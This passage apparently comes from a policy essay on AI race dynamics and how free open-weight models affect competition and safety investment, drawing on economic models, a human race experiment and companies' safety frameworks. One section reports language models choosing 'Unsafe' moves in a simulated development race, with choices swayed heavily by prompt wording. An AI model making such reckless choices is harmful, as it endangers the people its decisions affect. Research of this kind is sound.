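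In their model, a baseline for building could therefore reduce the danger between hostile states that are already racing. Stafford and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which cyber espionage leaves great powers with few secrets. They expect two hostile states to take fewer risks if openness brings them level. But they warn that openness would also turn incapable laggards into capable ones, which could increase the danger dramatically, and they suspect that additional competitors would make matters worse. Much would depend on how far a public baseline carries a laggard, since one that takes it only part of the way could leave it close enough to gamble but still too far behind to be careful.

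Their figures are best cases, because they report the least dangerous equilibrium whenever the model has several. The model also has only three levels of knowledge, so it can compare a large gap with a tie but can't show the effect of narrowing the gap slightly.

Stafford and colleagues describe a case in which sharing safety research, which Bostrom thinks is plausibly good, would raise the total risk of disaster. In their example, with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent, and hold back if it is above about 20 percent. A published safety technique that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead them to deploy something they would otherwise have avoided. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they may already be deploying their most dangerous versions, and the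 technique would then only make those versions safer.

### Laggards that have given up

In some patent-race models, a competitor that falls too far behind stops trying. Harris and Vickers were among the economists who studied such races in the 1980s. Stafford and colleagues cite later work by Scotchmer and Green (1990) and by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), which found that large gaps can discourage laggards. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in an AI race, a state that learns it is far behind may concede, which lowers the risk. But a public baseline that closes the gap could restart a race that had ended.

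A simple example without chance shows how. The first developer to finish a system gets a prize worth 10, less 0.25 for every month the work takes. Covering a remaining distance D in T months takes D²/T in effort, measured in the same units as the prize, so finishing faster takes more effort. The leader has a distance of 2 left. With no rival it would take four months, putting in 1 of effort and losing 1 to delay. To finish in the same time, a laggard with a distance of 6 left would have to put in 9 of effort and lose 1 to delay, which uses up the whole prize. The laggard gives up, and the leader can keep its four-month pace.

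Now suppose that published weights shorten the laggard's distance to 4. The laggard could finish in four months at a total cost of 5 and make a good profit. If the leader can commit to a finishing date that the laggard sees, it has to choose one early enough that the laggard would gain nothing by racing. That date is about 1.7 months away, because the laggard would have to spend as much as the prize is worth to finish by then. The leader now works more than twice as fast because the laggard could rejoin the race, even though it never does.

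The result changes again if the free model also halves the prize. Finishing in four months would still take the laggard 4 in effort and 1 in delay, which together now equal the whole prize. The laggard gives up, and the leader goes back to taking four months. In this example, a baseline for building therefore restarts the race only if it helps the laggard more than it shrinks the prize.

The smaller prize hardly matters to a government that wants power more than profit, so free weights may well bring it back into the race. Officials who have concluded that their country can't catch up in AI might spend their money on protecting it from other countries' systems. If somebody then publishes a strong model, and the country's researchers learn enough from it to come close to the frontier, the officials may decide that catching up is possible after all and pay for a much larger program. This is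 particularly likely if they believe that the first country to open a large enough gap will win everything.

Taylor's argument that free models weaken the race is about companies that depend on sales, so it doesn't apply to a race between governments. A better reply is that a free model provides neither chips nor data centers, so a government short of both might still conclude that it can't win. Officials who mainly want better hospitals and tax offices might also be satisfied with the free model and see less need for a program of their own.

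It is unclear whether the argument applies to China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although many in the United States describe the two countries as rivals in that race. If their judgment is right, a government with the means to race has so far held back, and a change in its view of its chances could matter a great deal. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish strong open-weight models, so Beijing would probably learn little from a foreign release about what its own researchers can do. The argument may fit other governments better, especially those that have money but no leading lab.

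Stafford and colleagues expect effort and corner-cutting to peak around the point where a race stops being competitive, though they didn't model a laggard that gives up. On that view, a public baseline would do the most harm if it brought a discouraged laggard back to that point, and would change little if it left the laggard far behind.

Free release may also weaken the leader's bargaining position. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models a technology race in which the leader shares some of its advances in return for the laggard's restraint on the most dangerous ones. Whether such a deal can hold depends on the gap between them, which in some cases must be neither too small nor too large. A public baseline narrows the gap without requiring any restraint from the laggard. A laggard that can download most of what the leader would have offered has less reason to promise restraint, so the leader would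 have to offer something closer to the frontier.

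## The view that competition continues above the baseline

A laggard that can download most of what a leader offers will bargain only for the rest, and customers may likewise pay only for what they can't get free. If a free model translates business letters as well as any paid one, nobody can earn much from translating letters, but a company whose model can run a week-long engineering project could still charge a great deal for that. On this view, a public baseline ends competition over what free models already do well, and developers keep competing over what those models can't do yet.

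Some earlier results support this view. In Taylor's model, improving the free model does not change a company's gain from an upgrade, as long as the free model is still worse than what the company already sells. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that build products on a provider's model. An open-weight model that behaves like the provider's gives these firms a better alternative when they negotiate, but equilibrium investment stays the same. In Gan's calibration, labs race harder if a losing lab keeps less business while the prize does not shrink.

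Taylor's result shows only that a company may have as much reason to improve its model as before. Older research on ordinary industries explains how it could have more reason to do so.

### The escape-competition effect

Economists have often expected competition to discourage innovation because it reduces what a successful innovator can earn, which is known as the Schumpeterian effect. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, point out that a firm already in the market compares its profit after an innovation with its profit without one. If competition reduces the profit without innovation more than the profit with it, the firm gains more by innovating. They call this the escape-competition effect.

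In the model, two firms in an industry advance one step at a time and are either level or one step apart. The leader earns π₁ a year and the laggard earns nothing. Level firms earn π₀ each, which ranges from half of π₁ if they collude fully to zero if they compete fully on price. Competition is defined as the share of π₁ that a level firm does not earn, so it runs from 0.5 to 1.

A firm pays n²/2 to do research at rate n, meaning an average of n steps forward a year. A laggard also catches up at rate h by copying, even if it does no research. If the leader takes another step, the laggard immediately learns the leader's previous technology, so the gap never exceeds one step and a leader has no reason to do research.

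When firms don't discount the future, the research n₀ of each level firm satisfies

n₀²/2 + h·n₀ = π₁ − π₀

Fiercer competition between level firms lowers their profit, π₀. This increases the extra profit from getting a step ahead, so level firms do more research. A laggard does less, because catching up would only make it level, and level firms now earn less.

The table works through a case with π₁ = 0.5 and h = 0.3.

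| Competition | Research by each level firm | Research by a laggard | Time with one firm ahead | Total steps a year, including copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

As competition grows, total innovation rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. When competition is weak, an industry is level for much of the time, so the extra effort of level firms matters most. When competition is strong, level firms break away quickly, and the industry spends most of its time with a discouraged laggard that has yet to catch up. The curve is so flat here that total innovation never moves by more than about 2 percent, even though level firms raise their research by 59 percent across the table. With the same π₁, total innovation would fall throughout as competition grows if h were below about 0.14, and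 rise throughout if h were above about 0.47.

A baseline that developers can build on resembles a higher h, since it lets laggards catch up without doing the work themselves. This extends the paper, which has no public baseline. If competition is at its maximum and h doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, each level firm cuts its research from 0.74 to 0.57, and a laggard cuts its own from 0.24 to 0.13. The best technology still advances about 12 percent faster, because it advances only when a level firm gets ahead, and free copying makes the firms level more often. In this example, published weights would reduce every developer's research while speeding up the frontier.

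### The evidence from British industry

Aghion and colleagues tested the inverted U on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by the average profit margin in the industry, with lower margins meaning more competition.

The fitted curve peaks at a margin of about 5 percent, close to that of the median industry. On this curve, an industry with a margin of 13 percent, the highest in the data, would produce about 30 percent as many patents as one at the peak, and an industry with a margin of 1 percent would produce about 69 percent as many. The predicted shortfall is therefore larger with too little competition than with too much.

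Innovation can also change competition, since a firm with a good patent may drive others out. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that affected competition but had little obvious connection with innovation, such as the privatizations under Margaret Thatcher and the opening of the European single market. This hardly changed the curve. The data also matched the model's further predictions that firms in more competitive industries would be further apart technologically, and that the inverted U would be steeper where firms were close together. When they used research spending instead of patents, on a much smaller sample, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

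This is fairly good evidence that competition often encourages innovation in ordinary industries, but it is a weaker guide to AI. A low profit margin doesn't show whether the pressure came from a rival or from a free alternative, and more patents don't mean more danger.

### When a baseline makes standing still worse

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, competition lowers the profit of level firms but does not change the leader's profit. A public baseline lowers both, so its effect depends on which profit falls more.

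In the earlier example, a company's model is worth 14 dollars a day to a customer, and its upgraded model would be worth 18. The example now also assumes that customers won't pay for a product unless it is worth at least 2 dollars a day more than the free one.

| Value of the free model | Company earns now | Company earns after upgrading | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
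| 13 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the free model improves from 10 to 13, the company loses 4 dollars if it doesn't upgrade and only 3 if it does. This gives it more reason to upgrade than before, which is the escape-competition effect. The gain from upgrading is largest, at almost 6 dollars, just after the free model passes 12 and the old product stops selling. After that, the company can't lose any more by not upgrading, so each further improvement in the free model reduces the gain, until it reaches zero at 17.

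A rising baseline could speed up a company whose current product is about to become worthless, and later stop it if its next product can't get far enough ahead of the baseline. The speedup would disappear if customers paid for any difference, however small.

Competition between paid products can also weaken the incentive to build more capable systems. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, models two AI developers that first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Competition can lower each developer's return on extra capability, partly because revenue then grows more slowly as both scale up. The model has no free alternative, but its results are a reason not to assume that competition always speeds up AI development.

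### If a large enough lead wins everything

In the pricing examples, a slightly larger lead is worth slightly more, at least above some minimum. A government may instead believe that the first country to get a distance X ahead of everyone else wins permanently. Everyone else has at least the free models, so the baseline determines how far a country must get to win.

Suppose the leading country has 100 points of capability, the best free model has 80, no rival is above 80, and winning requires a lead of X = 30 points. The country wins at 110. If somebody then publishes a free model at 90, the country must reach 120, so the remaining distance doubles from 10 points to 20. The prize doesn't change. If winning is worth 1,000 and each point costs 10, the country now has to spend 200 to win instead of 100, and it will still race unless it thinks a rival would get there first.

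If a company earns 5 a year for every point by which it leads the free model, a release that cuts its lead from 20 points to 10 cuts its income from 100 to 50, but one more point of progress still adds 5. In the threshold race, a country 20 points from the threshold gains nothing from the next 19 points by themselves and wins the whole prize with the twentieth. A country close to the threshold therefore has a very strong reason to hurry, while one far behind may have none.

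Real baselines keep rising, so whether the leader reaches the threshold depends on its speed. If free models always match what the leader had L months ago, the leader's margin over them is the progress it makes in L months. Suppose X, the margin needed for a decisive lead, is a year of progress at today's pace. The leader can then reach X at its current pace if free models trail by twelve months, but it has to double its pace if they trail by six and triple it if they trail by four. A baseline that follows closely would therefore push a determined leader to go faster, up to the point where the required speed is impossible and racing for a decisive lead makes no sense. The leader could also lengthen the lag by publishing less.

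The danger of a catastrophe may do little to slow such a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster hurts the winner and the loser alike, so its cost cancels out when comparing deploying with waiting. In a simplified version, suppose the AI is safe 80 percent of the time and is then worth 100, the second mover gets a share S of that value, and a disaster costs each side D. Going first is worth 80·(1 − S) − 0.2·D, and going second is worth 80·S − 0.2·D. The difference is 80·(1 − 2S), whatever D is. It is 80 if the second mover gets nothing and 16 if the second mover gets 40 percent.

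A public baseline would calm this race only if it raised S. The calculation assumes that someone will deploy at the same level of risk regardless. If a country's restraint persuaded its rival to wait too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, D would enter the calculation again.

It is doubtful that any lead would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence, and others who think espionage would soon erase any advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefit of winning. But the race depends on what governments believe. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

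### Why teams that are behind raise the baseline

The race can also lead teams to release the free baseline. In the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, teams far behind usually gain by publishing, because outside contributors help them more than the release helps their best rival.

A release can change which team is the publisher's best rival, so a team may publish even when another team gains more from it. Suppose team A stands at 100, B at 95 and C at 60. If C publishes, it gains 5 from outside contributors, A gains 1 and B gains 8. B then leads with 103 to A's 101. C's deficit to the best rival falls from 40 to 38, so C publishes, although B benefits more than C does.

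Teams can also publish in part, for example by releasing a model's weights but not its training data. In the example, suppose every gain is proportional to how much C releases. C does best by releasing about 71 percent of its work, because at that point A and B are tied at 100.7 and C's deficit is down to 37.1. Anything more would help B, by then the best rival, more than it helped C. So a team with no hope of winning can turn a race with a clear leader into a dead heat. If capabilities are public, the 2013 model treats that as the most dangerous situation. (The numbers are illustrative.)

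In a threshold race, a laggard would have another reason to publish. A strong free model moves the finish line further from the leader, and a country that can't win might give its work away to achieve that. Mladenovic and colleagues include no threshold and no choice about safety in their model, so both of these links are extensions of it. They also measure social benefit by total scientific progress, which is questionable if the progress is dangerous.

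### A race in which everybody shares

If only the laggards publish, the leaders keep competing above the baseline in private. Young (*Who's Driving?*, 2025) asks when the leaders would share as well. In the model, each developer decides how much of its computing power to commit and whether to share its results. Shared results add to a common pool of knowledge, which grows by β times the combined capability of everyone who shares. Each developer gains μ per unit of the pool and loses ξ per unit of its rivals' capability.

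Young gives three conditions under which sharing by everyone is an equilibrium. Audits have to be affordable. The pool also has to grow fast enough, which means

β > γ + ξ/μ

where γ is the boost that sharing gives a developer's own progress. And the punishment for leaving has to hurt, so ξ must be at least the private gain from going alone divided by the weight developers give to the next period.

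Developers' fear of their rivals, ξ, must therefore be strong enough to make exclusion a real threat, but not so strong that they would rather keep everything to themselves. Suppose the private gain is 1, the weight on the next period is 0.9, μ is 1, γ is 0.1 and β is 1.5. Then ξ must lie between 1.11 and 1.4. If the pool grew more slowly, with β at 1.2, no value of ξ would work.

The result is less encouraging than it sounds. Young only sketches the proof, and in the equations a developer's capability depends on its own resources, skill and sharing, but not on the pool. Sharing therefore never makes a rival stronger. Leaders worry that it will, and Mladenovic and colleagues build that effect into their model. If sharing did strengthen rivals, a leader would need much better reasons to share.

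Young also sketches a consortium to put the idea into practice. Its core members would need, for example, a fifth of the computing power of the leading labs and 80 percent of the best benchmark scores. They would share weights with one another in real time, and a member caught cheating would lose access within 72 hours. Outsiders would get the weights late or not at all, so this would not be a public baseline. It might still end the race among members, as Gan's ideal case does, while the consortium kept its lead over everybody else.

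Such deals are hard to make even among a few labs. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) lists what each pair would have to do, including finding data and discoveries that fit together without conflict, dividing the gains and checking that the other side complies. Having few labs makes violations easier to see but doesn't remove these tasks. Young adds that a lab could train a small model below the detection limit and scale it up later, and that the United States and China might each form a bloc, in which case the race would continue between the blocs.

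### Can a leader still get ahead?

Competition can continue above the baseline only if a leader can open a gap and hold it for a while. In the step-by-step model, a firm that is already ahead does no research, because copying would keep its lead at one step anyway. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its every advance immediately appeared in free models.

Free models have improved a great deal but have not yet caught up with the leading closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the gap between open-weight and closed models as narrow, with no visible tendency for the closed models to pull away. A steady gap means that the leaders have kept improving too, as this view predicts. But a narrow gap would also be consistent with leaders that race only because laggards are close behind, so its size can't show why the leaders are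 racing.

The same study does not rule out open-weight models overtaking closed ones. If they did, the frontier itself would be free, and no company could charge for a model slightly behind it.

### Who pays for the lead?

Competition above the baseline also requires buyers who will pay for the extra capability. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* quotes an estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about 10 dollars on a leading US model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek's. For a programmer whose time costs 100 dollars an hour, the expensive model pays for itself if it saves about six more minutes in each hour. Many professional users would probably accept that. Someone who wants a recipe or a cover letter wouldn't, and US firms have been moving some of their work to Chinese models to save money. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) discusses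 one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative prices and capabilities, so at least some buyers respond to a lead in capability.

Companies may also compete on something other than capability. The study of market reactions concludes that competitive pressure falls mainly on the model, which is only one part of what the large companies sell. They can try to earn money from distribution, proprietary data and customer relationships. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a customer who builds an application on a developer's model and gets better at adapting that model with use, which makes the customer less likely to switch to a newcomer's model.

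The developer then decides how open to be based on how much the customer learns. If learning is weak, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that it will lose the customer later. If learning is stronger, it discloses less to make a rival's model harder to adopt. If learning is very strong, it cuts its fee and opens up again, because the customer has become attached to its model. None of these strategies requires a more capable model. If most companies competed this way, they would keep competing above the baseline without much of a race in capability.

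Governments might also pay for a lead that no customer wants. A capability race above the baseline is therefore more likely to last where governments fund it, or where professional users earn enough from a better model to cover its price.

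## Do developers cut safety when rivals are close or ahead?

All three views assume that competition affects how much care developers take. In most of the models, this effect follows from the payoffs the modellers chose. Some direct evidence comes from an experiment with people, a repeat of that experiment with language models, and the rules AI companies have written about their rivals.

### People in a simulated race

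Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people to play their race game between June 2024 and July 2025 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In the game, a Safe choice moves a company one step and an Unsafe choice moves it one and a half. Players could see their rival's last choice, progress, points and accumulated risk, and the 100-point prize was worth £2. Of the 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

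For each maximum setback risk, the table compares the players' choices from the second round on with what an evolutionary model of the same game predicts at its main setting.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60. They weren't. The players' attitude to risk, which the experimenters measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices either. Only the 10 percent group, added later, behaved differently, with about 8 percentage points more Unsafe play. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite order, but the averages and the test statistics both show more Unsafe play at 10 percent.)

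It may seem odd that people took so many risks when the maximum was 90 percent. But the risk depends on the share of Unsafe rounds, and half a step is enough to win. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always Safe. A company that goes Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead with 110.4 points and a 10 percent risk of losing them, so it averages 99.4. If it had stayed Safe, it would have tied and earned 59. If the rival also goes Unsafe once, in a different round, they tie again and average 54 each. So both end up worse off than if neither had taken the risk. (These figures are calculated from the published rules.)

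### Copying a rival and falling behind

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. At those odds, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time.

The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind makes people less careful, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would move a player's chance from 50 to 57 percent. The p-value, the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none, was 0.048, 0.113 and 0.064 in three versions of the analysis. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to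 choose Unsafe again. When the regression did not separate cases by the previous round's choices, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

The associations are hard to interpret partly because Unsafe choices put a player ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran these analyses only after their registered predictions had failed, and they caution against treating the associations as causal.

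Players who are behind might also take risks because of the game's rules. Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, so one that expects to lose risks nothing by going Unsafe and earns 1.4 more points per round, whatever its rival does. A player could choose Unsafe for this reason without any fear of falling behind. Real companies that are behind don't have this protection, because their unsafe systems can still cause accidents.

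The experiment had no public baseline, but its estimate for rounds after mutual safety gives a rough idea of what would happen if one helped the laggard catch up. If two players would each go Unsafe half the time when level, then when they are one step apart the laggard goes Unsafe 57 percent of the time and the leader 43 percent. When the laggard catches up, both go to 50 percent and the average doesn't change. The average stays the same because the regression treats one player's lead as the other's deficit, so the experiment can't settle whether a smaller gap is good or bad. The 2013 model predicts that only the leader matters, and in the experiment, as in the model, the leader takes more risks as the gap closes, though the effect is small and uncertain.

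The finding about copying may matter more. If a developer that is behind releases a powerful free model with few safeguards, other developers could see the release as an Unsafe move and make Unsafe moves too, even if their positions in the race have hardly changed.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models on the same game, collecting 60 sequences of play from each. The figures below give their Unsafe choices over the first five rounds.

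| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People and models differed more in their spread than in their averages. Individual people went from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range. The researchers grouped all the sequences by similarity and found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the people. Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and in each, both companies were Safe in the first round.

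Some models also responded to different things than people did. The researchers trained a program to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last choice provided 48 percent of the program's predictive information for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, and only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended mostly on the gap between the companies. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

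In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84 and 87 percent. If a public baseline brought the last company level with the leaders, GPT-5-nano might therefore choose Unsafe less often, while GPT-5.4-nano would hardly change. This extrapolation is shaky because the researchers didn't assign positions at random. When they told GPT-5-nano that its company's executive liked risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Companies that often choose Unsafe tend to become leaders, so the reversal may not mean that being ahead causes recklessness.

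A sentence describing the executive's attitude changed behaviour far more than position in the race did. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models tested. The game's wording also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never played Unsafe when the game was about technology companies, but did so up to a third of the time when the same rules came with a different story.

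The models also probably didn't always understand the game. When tested, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The researchers didn't report the same test for the larger models. These results are therefore poor evidence about how a company would behave, but better evidence that a company shouldn't leave such decisions to a language model, because the answer would depend heavily on the model and the wording of the question.

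### From players to companies

A company has far more at stake than £2, but it isn't obvious which way that changes the result. Boards, safety staff, insurers and regulators can all slow a company down, and a company that plans to stay in business has a reputation to protect. A game between strangers that lasts about ten rounds has none of these restraints. But the game also leaves out the hazard externality, which gives a real company less reason to be careful.

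Companies also know less about each other. The players could see at once whether their rival had gone Unsafe, but a lab rarely knows how much testing a competitor has skipped. It may cut its own testing because it wrongly assumes a competitor has done so, or it may miss a real cut and carry on as before.

Competition can improve some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models firms that build products on a provider's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers wrong legal advice. Mistakes cost a firm money, and a firm that makes fewer can take business from its competitors. Firms therefore usually spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work. The model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks,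 which customers can't compare when they choose a chatbot.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

Companies' published safety policies are closer to the decisions developers actually make. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages the most serious risks from its models. Under the update, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

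OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, and would publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In it, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

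A release triggers the clause, so a public baseline could set it off directly. A strong open-weight model with weak safeguards would qualify if OpenAI regarded its maker as a frontier developer and the model as high-risk. The clause doesn't depend on how close the rival is, so a developer well behind OpenAI could trigger it by releasing a dangerous model.

### What Anthropic's rules allow

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter on paper. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment was not quite as binding as it looked, because, according to an advocate of the change in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers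 didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on February 24 with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic reasoned that total risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

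The commitments apply to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. As of July 2026, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives these terms:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
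| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
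| Neither of these is true | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic doesn't list the last row as a separate case, but it follows from the other two. It covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or its safety is in doubt, the case that worries most race modellers. A leader that isn't sure how far ahead it is falls between the first two rows, because the first commitment requires "clear evidence".

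A baseline for building could therefore weaken the first commitment even if it contained nothing dangerous. Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead and is delaying a model to finish its safety work. If published weights or research then bring a competitor within a few months, Anthropic may decide that it no longer has a significant lead, which would end its obligation to delay. Similarly, the leader's safety in the 2013 model depends on its lead. The policy doesn't mention public baselines in these terms, so this link is an inference.

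Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, or stronger ones, whatever other companies do. It also commits to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if the measure is much better than its own and would cost no more to adopt. In that case competition would improve safety, though Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model to match the measure.

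In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. In the July text, Anthropic goes a little further and writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the commitments don't cover, but this is a statement of intent that nobody can enforce.

### A danger that is already public

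OpenAI's clause depends on an argument about added risk. If a criminal can already download a model that helps with a cyberattack, refusing the same help in a second model prevents little harm and inconveniences honest users. The second company should therefore ask how much risk its release adds to what the first model already poses.

This reasoning is fairly strong for open-weight models with equal capabilities, because nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker when the first model runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can fix the safeguards or shut the model down. A second unsafe model would then remove the chance to undo the first mistake.

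The argument also becomes weaker as companies use it repeatedly. Suppose the existing free models create a 1 percent risk of a major attack each year, and each company treats a 10 percent increase in that risk as too small to matter. The first release raises the risk to 1.1 percent, the second to 1.21 percent, and after seven releases it has almost doubled. Every company can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, would avoid this problem, but it would make each company answer for risks that others created.

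OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far one company can cut safety, but it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else. If that developer protects its model at level 3 out of 10, a company at level 8 could drop to 4 and still keep the promise. A second company with the same promise could do the same, but neither could go below 3 unless another developer did first. The promise prevents two careful companies from using each other's cuts to justify endless further cuts, but it doesn't bring safety back up.

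Most importantly, the argument applies to misuse but not to loss of control. We can't infer from a free model's ability to help a hacker whether a much more capable system inside a lab will pursue goals its developers didn't intend. That danger isn't public yet, and another company's release doesn't make it less serious. Anthropic's reasoning can apply to loss of control because it depends on who would lead if a careful company stopped. But it holds only if the careful company does better than the competitor that would replace it, which outsiders can't easily check.

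### What a voluntary pause would prove

When a company stops training or keeps a finished model to itself, that seems to be evidence against the race models, but how strong it is depends on the circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leading firm would slow down if the danger were high enough, even against a rival that never does. An accident in a company's own tests could convince its managers that the danger is that high. By pausing, they would be protecting the company, as the model predicts, and they might race again once they had fixed the problem. A pause without an accident, while a close rival kept going, would be much better evidence that competition doesn't decide how careful a company is.

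The length of a pause also matters. By Gan's formula, a lab that is level with two rivals loses less than one percentage point of its chance of winning if it falls two weeks behind, but if it falls a year behind, its chance drops from a third to 17 percent. A company could take several short pauses even in a close race with little effect on its chance of winning, so short pauses don't show that it would accept a long one. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

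Withholding a finished model sets a company back less in the race, because the company can still use the model for its own research. But it loses revenue, and the share it loses grows as the free public baseline improves. In the earlier example based on Taylor's model, when the free model is worth 10 dollars a day to a customer, a company that withholds its upgrade still earns half of what it would earn by releasing it. That share falls to a fifth at 13 dollars and to nothing at 16. A rising baseline therefore makes it harder for a company that depends on sales to hold a model back, even when it has no close rival among the paid products. A company with enough investors' money could wait longer.

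A company's stated reasons for pausing and resuming can also show whether safety or competition drove its decisions. If it resumes because its safeguards now work, both decisions were about safety. If it resumes because a competitor has caught up, it has followed the logic of Anthropic's first commitment, under which the duty to delay ends when the company loses its lead. If it says it resumed because a free model had already made the danger public, that would be the clearest sign that the free baseline had shortened the pause.

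## How fast free models catch up and how leading developers respond

A free model can change a leading developer's decisions only if it is good enough and arrives soon enough. Open-weight models are the closest existing thing to a public baseline, so events around them in 2025 and 2026 are the best available test of the three views. However, they differ from a guaranteed public service in ways that affect the result.

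### What published weights leave out

Published weights are in one respect more dependable than a free chatbot, because the developer can't change or withdraw a model that people already run themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. But nobody has promised to publish the next model. Alibaba publishes smaller Qwen models but offers its larger Qwen 4 only as a hosted service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If developers publish mainly when they are behind, as Mladenovic and colleagues argue, new releases could stop when one of them takes the lead.

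A provider also has to add to a model's weights before it can offer a service. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) lists what is needed: software that manages the model's work, tools such as a web browser, a way to look up current information, servers, and a contract that makes somebody responsible. Within days of launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough servers. A public service would need enough capacity for everybody.

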